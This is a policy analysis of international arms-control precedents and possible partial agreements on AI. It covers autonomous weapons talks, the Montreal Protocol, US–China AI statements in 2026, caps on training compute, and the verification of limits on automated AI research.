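| Fissile material | Consensus | Partly disputed | Expected by most supporters | No sustained negotiations |
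| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Agreed in September 2026 | None in the draft | Two more years of talks |

In their review of past arms control, Scharre and Lamberth distinguish whether states want an agreement from whether one could work. In deciding whether they want one, states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, danger to civilians or instability it causes. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, and find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. Whether an agreement can work depends on how clear it is, whether armies can comply, whether others can verify that they do, and how many states have to take part.

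The landmine treaty is the clearest test of whether military value explains states' positions, because mines became more important to some of its parties while the text stayed the same. After Russia invaded Ukraine, governments near Russia began to see mines as a way to slow an attack. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. None of them had found a new problem with definitions or inspections. Military value could also explain Russia's praise for autonomous weapons and the reluctance of other countries developing them to restrict them.

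China and Ukraine are harder to explain this way. Both are working on military autonomy, yet the Guardian counted them among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). They may expect a ban to restrain their enemies more than themselves. China has also proposed banning only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they are activated. Such a ban would cover little that an army would want. A government also risks little by supporting a treaty that it expects someone else to block.

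Disagreement over what a treaty should cover did less to stall the talks on autonomous weapons than those on fissile material. In the nuclear talks, Pakistan and India each favour a treaty that the other rejects, much like the two blocs at the cloning talks. Pakistan may also want time to produce more fissile material, and its stated position would be the same either way. In the autonomous weapons talks, delegates removed the paragraph on manufacturing and still did not get a binding mandate. Russia and Türkiye did not want any new binding obligations, and did not ask for a treaty with a different scope.

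Poor definitions cannot be the main obstacle if states agreed on a definition in September and still failed to agree on negotiations in November. States may have agreed easily only because the definition had no legal consequences, so the dispute could return when a ban depends on it. But negotiators can usually settle definitions once they want a treaty. Those who wrote the cluster munitions treaty settled a difficult one. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target on its own, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy or disable itself.

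Verification has had even less influence on whether talks began. In 2004 the United States decided that a fissile material treaty could not be verified effectively, and it later proposed one without inspections. It dropped this position in 2009, but the talks are still blocked. The landmine and cluster munition bans succeeded without routine inspections. Verification may become a serious problem for autonomous weapons later, because an army could easily change a weapon's software. But the main objectors did not give it as their reason in September.

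If the November conference had decided by vote rather than consensus, it would probably have produced a negotiating mandate. More than 95 countries supported a treaty there, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Anews. The consensus rule did not prevent the blinding laser protocol, because the military powers were willing to accept it. Supporters of a fissile material treaty could move the talks to the General Assembly, but a treaty without Pakistan and India would not restrain two of the countries most likely to be producing material for weapons. Only about nine countries would have to change their behavior much, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty already restricts the rest. Scharre and Lamberth expect agreement to be easier when it needs fewer states, but each of these countries has a strong position because no other country can replace it.

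Autonomous weapons fall between mines and fissile material in how much a treaty could achieve if key states stayed out. A treaty without the United States and Russia could still commit many governments not to buy or use the weapons, and could make companies in those countries reluctant to supply them. That would be worth more if cheap autonomous drones spread to small armies and armed groups, as the UN human rights office fears. The treaty would do little to protect soldiers and civilians in a war between powers that had not joined. Supporters of a treaty are divided over whether to accept one that leaves such powers out. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another place to negotiate, but South Africa, which wants a binding mandate, warned in September against taking the talks out of the CCW.

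## Whether a partial agreement on AI is feasible

A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would be a partial agreement, one that falls short of the prohibition its supporters want. For AI in general, a partial agreement may be the most that states will accept for some years. Its value depends on what it leaves out and on whether governments can add the missing parts later.

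### Five ways to settle for less

Negotiators can reduce what they ask for in five ways, and they can combine them:

- **Fewer acts.** The parties ban some dangerous activities and leave others legal, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty did with underground tests.
- **A higher threshold.** The ban covers only the largest cases, such as training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁴.
- **Fewer parties.** Two countries or a small group accept limits that others do not.
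- **A limited time.** The limits expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew them.
- **No legal force.** Governments or companies make a declaration or a pledge.

The usefulness of a partial agreement depends on whether it covers the activities that cause the harm, whether others can detect breaches, whether it would last if countries outside it continued those activities, and whether it helps or hinders a wider agreement.

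A treaty that bans only some acts works badly if the acts it leaves legal are good substitutes for the banned ones. If the treaty bans projects above a certain size, a higher threshold usually makes breaches easier to detect, because the largest projects are the hardest to hide, and it affects only a few companies. But projects below the threshold may also be dangerous, or may become dangerous as algorithms improve.

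An agreement among fewer parties is easier to reach. Baker sees a strong case for quickly making a "minimally viable" agreement, since only a few countries have leading AI developers. He worries most about legitimacy, because an accident would harm countries that had no say in the rules. He suggests that a small group should commit to seeking a global agreement, let any state join on the same terms, and offer access to advanced systems as an incentive.

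Which states form the group also matters. Baker's example is the United States and its allies, who could agree fairly easily but would leave out China. MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are rough estimates from 2025, but the difference between them is a good reason to include China.

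A time limit on a ban can reassure a government that doubts the danger, because the government does not have to give up the technology for good. But everyone can prepare for the ban to end. Suppose a company is about to start a 100-day training run when a one-year ban begins, and it doubles its computing power during the ban. It can then finish the run in 50 days, so the ban delays the model by 315 days instead of 365. Later models might arrive no later than they would have without the ban.

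Countries can agree quickly on a pledge without legal force because nobody has to ratify it, but the next government can drop it. A binding agreement can still demand little, as the climate treaties show. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* contrasts the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits and probably discouraged some large polluters from joining, with the Paris Agreement, which has more than 190 parties. The Paris Agreement obliges each party to submit a target but not to meet it. A binding AI treaty that required only national plans could likewise attract many countries but change little.

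### Stepping stone or substitute

Supporters argue that a modest agreement makes a stronger one more likely, because officials learn to work together, inspectors test their methods on something less sensitive, and each side sees whether the other keeps its word. Opponents argue that a weak agreement replaces the stronger one, because politicians can claim to have dealt with the problem and public pressure fades. They also argue that it may appear to legitimise what it leaves out, as opponents of research cloning feared.

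A made-up example can show when to accept a partial agreement and when to hold out for a full one. Suppose a full agreement is worth 100, a partial one 20 and no agreement 0, and that holding out gives a 30 percent chance of a full agreement and otherwise leads to no agreement. Holding out is then worth 30. If the chance of a full agreement after a partial one is p, accepting the partial one is worth 20 × (1 − p) + 100 × p, which exceeds 30 when p is above 12.5 percent. With these values, a supporter of a full agreement should accept the partial one even if doing so halves the chance of a full one to 15 percent.

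If the partial agreement is worth only 2, p must be above about 29 percent, so even a small loss of momentum makes the agreement a mistake. The substitute argument is therefore strongest against symbolic agreements. An agreement that prevents a good deal of harm by itself can be worthwhile even if it slows the campaign for a better one.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of a partial agreement that became a nearly complete one. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A 1985 framework convention had required cooperation and research but no cuts. The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and halve it by the late 1990s. Halving it would only have slowed the damage to the ozone layer, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

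In 1990 the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and two years later industrial countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996. The parties also added other chemicals to the list, and every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

The 1987 text helped in several ways. It required regular scientific reviews. A two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision would bind every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that states had to ratify. Parties could not buy CFCs from countries outside the protocol, so outsiders lost customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts, and China and India joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the change.

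Substitutes for CFCs mattered at least as much. The largest manufacturer, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and companies that could sell the replacements had a reason to want a ban. Violations could also be detected from abroad. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

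A treaty on AI could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, reviews and trade restrictions, with chips in place of CFCs. It could also draw on the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which already assesses the evidence. But refrigerators work about as well with other coolants, and there is no similar substitute for a more capable AI system. Specialised systems could provide some of the benefits, in medicine for example, but companies that expect to profit from general systems would have much less reason to support a ban than DuPont had to support one on CFCs.

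### The chemical weapons accord of 1990

On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to reduce their stockpiles to 5,000 tons each. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 tons. The accord was partial because it bound only two countries and let both keep some weapons. Baker cites it as a precedent for a small agreement that commits its parties to seek a global one, and says it eventually led to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

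The accord deserves only part of the credit for the convention. States had been negotiating a global ban on chemical weapons in Geneva since the early 1980s, and the accord never entered into force. But it removed a possible obstacle to the convention, because the two countries with by far the largest stockpiles had agreed to destroy most of them under inspection. In 1991 Bush also gave up his demand to keep 2 percent of the American stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the convention.

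The 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union could lead to a wider treaty because both governments already wanted to get rid of old weapons that were dangerous to store and had little military use. The Cold War was also ending, which made inspections easier to accept. Leading AI systems, by contrast, are new and valuable, and relations between Washington and Beijing are very different from those between Washington and Moscow then. Still, if the United States and China could agree on a limit, they would remove the largest obstacle to a wider treaty, as the superpowers did with chemical weapons.

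### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and did not mention any way to verify compliance.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, however, said that AI must always remain under human control. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

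The Chinese government published almost the same commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The main difference is that the American version uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. This is good evidence that the two governments reached a real agreement, but they agreed only to talk. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

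The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

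VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so nobody can settle which version is right. Xi's published remarks were more general, calling for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

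On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

APEC as a whole achieved less. Two days before the summit, the Chinese chair of its senior officials claimed an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). But in their text, the leaders only commended the forum's efforts to advance discussions, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026).

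### Voluntary accords and calls for a framework

Other governments have mostly issued declarations. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control. The same week, Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

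On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. Meta and Nvidia also signed, although their leaders want to develop AI at full speed, which suggests that the accord includes no commitment to slow down. It could still help a later treaty if it produced auditors that governments trusted.

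At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados in November, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to have to accept its principles before they could sell AI in a country. That would give a voluntary text some force, because companies that refused would lose customers. How much force would depend on whether governments with large markets passed laws to require this, and on what the principles required in practice.

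Guterres asked for a framework on AI risks at the same summit, but this is only an early step towards an agreement. States have not yet given anyone a mandate to negotiate one.

| Status | What it covers | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in published statements | Human control of nuclear weapons use; the AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China |
| Agreed as a declaration | Human control of AI | 22 countries |
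| Announced by American officials, without an agreed text | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | United States, on behalf of both countries |
| Voluntary pledge | Internal controls and outside audits | White House and six companies |
| Requested | A framework for managing AI risks | UN Secretary-General |
| Proposed by advocates and some legislators | Caps on training runs; a halt to AI systems improving themselves; a ban on superintelligence | MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, protest groups and others |

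The measure in the last row has attracted more public support this year. TVN-2's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that about 150 people marched in San Francisco before the Shenzhen summit to demand a US–China treaty against superintelligence, and that campaigners held rallies in about twenty cities. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A treaty would need much more support than this, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a proposal to cap training.

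### The governments and companies that reject limits

Trump told the other APEC leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence). In the same speech, quoted in the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. He announced the guardrails with Xi the next day. The speech and the announcement are compatible if he mainly objects to rules made by international bodies and would accept a deal between two leaders. But he also rejected "anything" that would control the technology, so the guardrails may restrict very little.

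The strongest argument for Bessent's position is about defence. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. If a rival cheated on a limit, a country that observed it could lose both its lead and its ability to defend itself. This is a good reason to refuse a limit that nobody can verify, but a weaker reason to refuse one that both sides can check. A lead also does not protect a country from an accident in one of its own laboratories.

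Companies disagree. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but he also wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries. Views differ even within companies. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". In the passages VOA quoted, he did not call for a treaty.

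China might not accept a limit on development, even though it talks more about safety and cooperation than the United States does. In July Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build up their own capabilities. Open models are popular with countries that cannot afford to train their own, so restricting them would hurt China's standing there. Open models would also help outsiders catch up during any halt, because developers could start from published weights instead of from nothing.

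### Four candidates

The judgements in the table assume that governments would draft each agreement competently, and the paragraphs below give the reasons for them.

| Agreement | Does it reach the harm? | Can others detect breaches? | Does it survive outsiders? | Does it help a wider agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use | One catastrophic use | Hardly | Mostly | A little |
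| US–China limit on large training runs | Possibly, depending on the cap | Yes, at first | For perhaps two years | Yes, if it can be tightened |
| Pacing of automated AI research | Directly, if the main danger is rapid self-improvement | Poorly | Not for long | Uncertain |
| Staged version of the MIRI draft | Only in the later stages | Better with each stage | More easily as others join | Yes, unless it stalls |

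#### Human control of nuclear weapons

The 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons covers only one use of AI, though a terrible one. Neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system, so nobody can verify compliance. Verification matters less here than for most promises, because leaders have strong reasons of their own not to let software start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the statement probably changed little. Countries that did not join don't undermine it much either, since American and Chinese leaders would want to keep this control whatever Russia did.

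The agreement Bessent described in 2026 would extend the same principle from nuclear weapons to other military operations. There is no public evidence that the earlier statement led to this wider promise, which is also harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specified which decisions people must make. An officer who approves every recommendation is still technically involved in the decision. Liao also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. The two sides could usefully develop these scenarios together in the new dialogue without having to reveal their weapons.

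#### A limit on large training runs

A partial agreement could bind only the US and China, cover only the largest training runs and expire after a set period. For example, the two governments could ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP for three years. That threshold is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and a thousand times the cap in the MIRI draft, so the ban would not affect most developers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of that size would occupy about 290,000 chips for 100 days, in data centres easily visible by satellite.

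The cap would have to fall each year as algorithms improve. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, the two governments would have roughly three years before an equivalent run became too small for satellites to find reliably. They would have less time if developers spread a run over many smaller sites or over a longer period.

Three years is also longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect before outsiders catch up. The parties could gain time by denying those outsiders chips. The United States already has export controls that could help do this, but it is using them against China. On 16 November it restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy. China objected to the new rules. It would have little reason to help enforce a limit while it was itself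 a target of export controls, so a deal would probably have to relax some of them.

Another problem, as Trump has pointed out, is that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are many years behind. If so, the United States can still offer something China wants. If Chinese chip makers catch up, offering or withholding American chips would have less influence on China, and the parties would have to track two supply chains.

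Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so it is unclear whether this limit would prevent the harm. A cap above every existing training run would also restrict little at first, so governments might accept it and critics could call it symbolic. A rule that lowers the cap on a schedule, like the Montreal Protocol's, would address that criticism. In a treaty with two parties, however, no majority could outvote a party that wanted to stop lowering the cap.

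#### Pacing automated AI research

Some supporters of a slowdown worry less about the size of training runs than about recursive self-improvement, which could turn a gap of a few months between companies or countries into a very large one. Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, wants governments to halt this process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder approach in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting such evaluators in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

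To verify compliance with an agreement, inspectors would need something to measure. Suppose a person had to approve each experiment that AI systems propose, and a company's systems could run 100,000 experiments a day. If the company has 500 reviewers who each study 20 proposals a day, it can run 10,000 experiments, so the rule cuts the number of experiments by 90 percent. But if each reviewer only glances at the proposals and approves 200 a day, the company can run all 100,000 and still claim to comply. To distinguish these cases, an inspector would have to judge how carefully the reviewers were thinking about each proposal.

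Governments could instead limit the computing power that companies use for automated research. Inspectors would have to distinguish an AI system improving its successor from one writing software for a customer, and the two may look almost the same from outside. Evaluators inside the company could do better, because they could see the projects and talk to the staff. Companies might accept evaluators from an independent auditor in their own country, but China and the United States would be much slower to accept them from each other.

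Companies that stay outside an agreement are a bigger problem for a limit on automated AI research than for a cap on training. If automated research speeds itself up, a company that ignores the limit gains more from every month that the others wait. A pledge by two or three companies would therefore last only as long as they were comfortably ahead. Competitors that agree to slow down might also break competition law, so they would probably need governments to authorise the agreement. The most promising first step may be an agreement to report how much research AI systems do and how fast it is going. This would give governments a warning and common figures to negotiate over, although it would not slow anyone down.

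#### Building up to the full MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They therefore describe a staged version that starts from present conditions and builds up to the full text. For example, governments could first register new AI chips and large data centres, then notify one another of large training runs, then cap those runs, and finally lower the cap and restrict research.

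The early stages would make the later ones possible, since nobody can enforce a cap without knowing where the chips are, but they would not prevent a dangerous system. Even if the later stages never came, the partial agreement would have some value, because governments could use a chip register to fight smuggling and notifications to prepare for new capabilities.

The process could stop halfway. If each of four stages needs fresh consent, and each has a 70 percent chance of getting it, the chance of reaching the last one is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The parties could instead write dates into the first agreement, so that each stage begins automatically unless both governments vote to delay it. A government that wanted to stop would then have to either withdraw or persuade the other to agree to a delay, though one that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

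A slow schedule has its own risk, since Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder over time. Governments that spent ten years building trust might find that they could no longer enforce the cap they had prepared for. Baker points out that states took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of international control over nuclear material to an agreed statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he doubts that they will have as long for AI.

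He also thinks that a serious accident or a sudden jump in capability could make governments willing to accept binding rules quickly. If an incident channel and a chip register were already in place, officials could agree on what had happened and find the machines involved without first negotiating how. The United States and China have agreed to set up the channel but have not said how it will work or announced a joint register.
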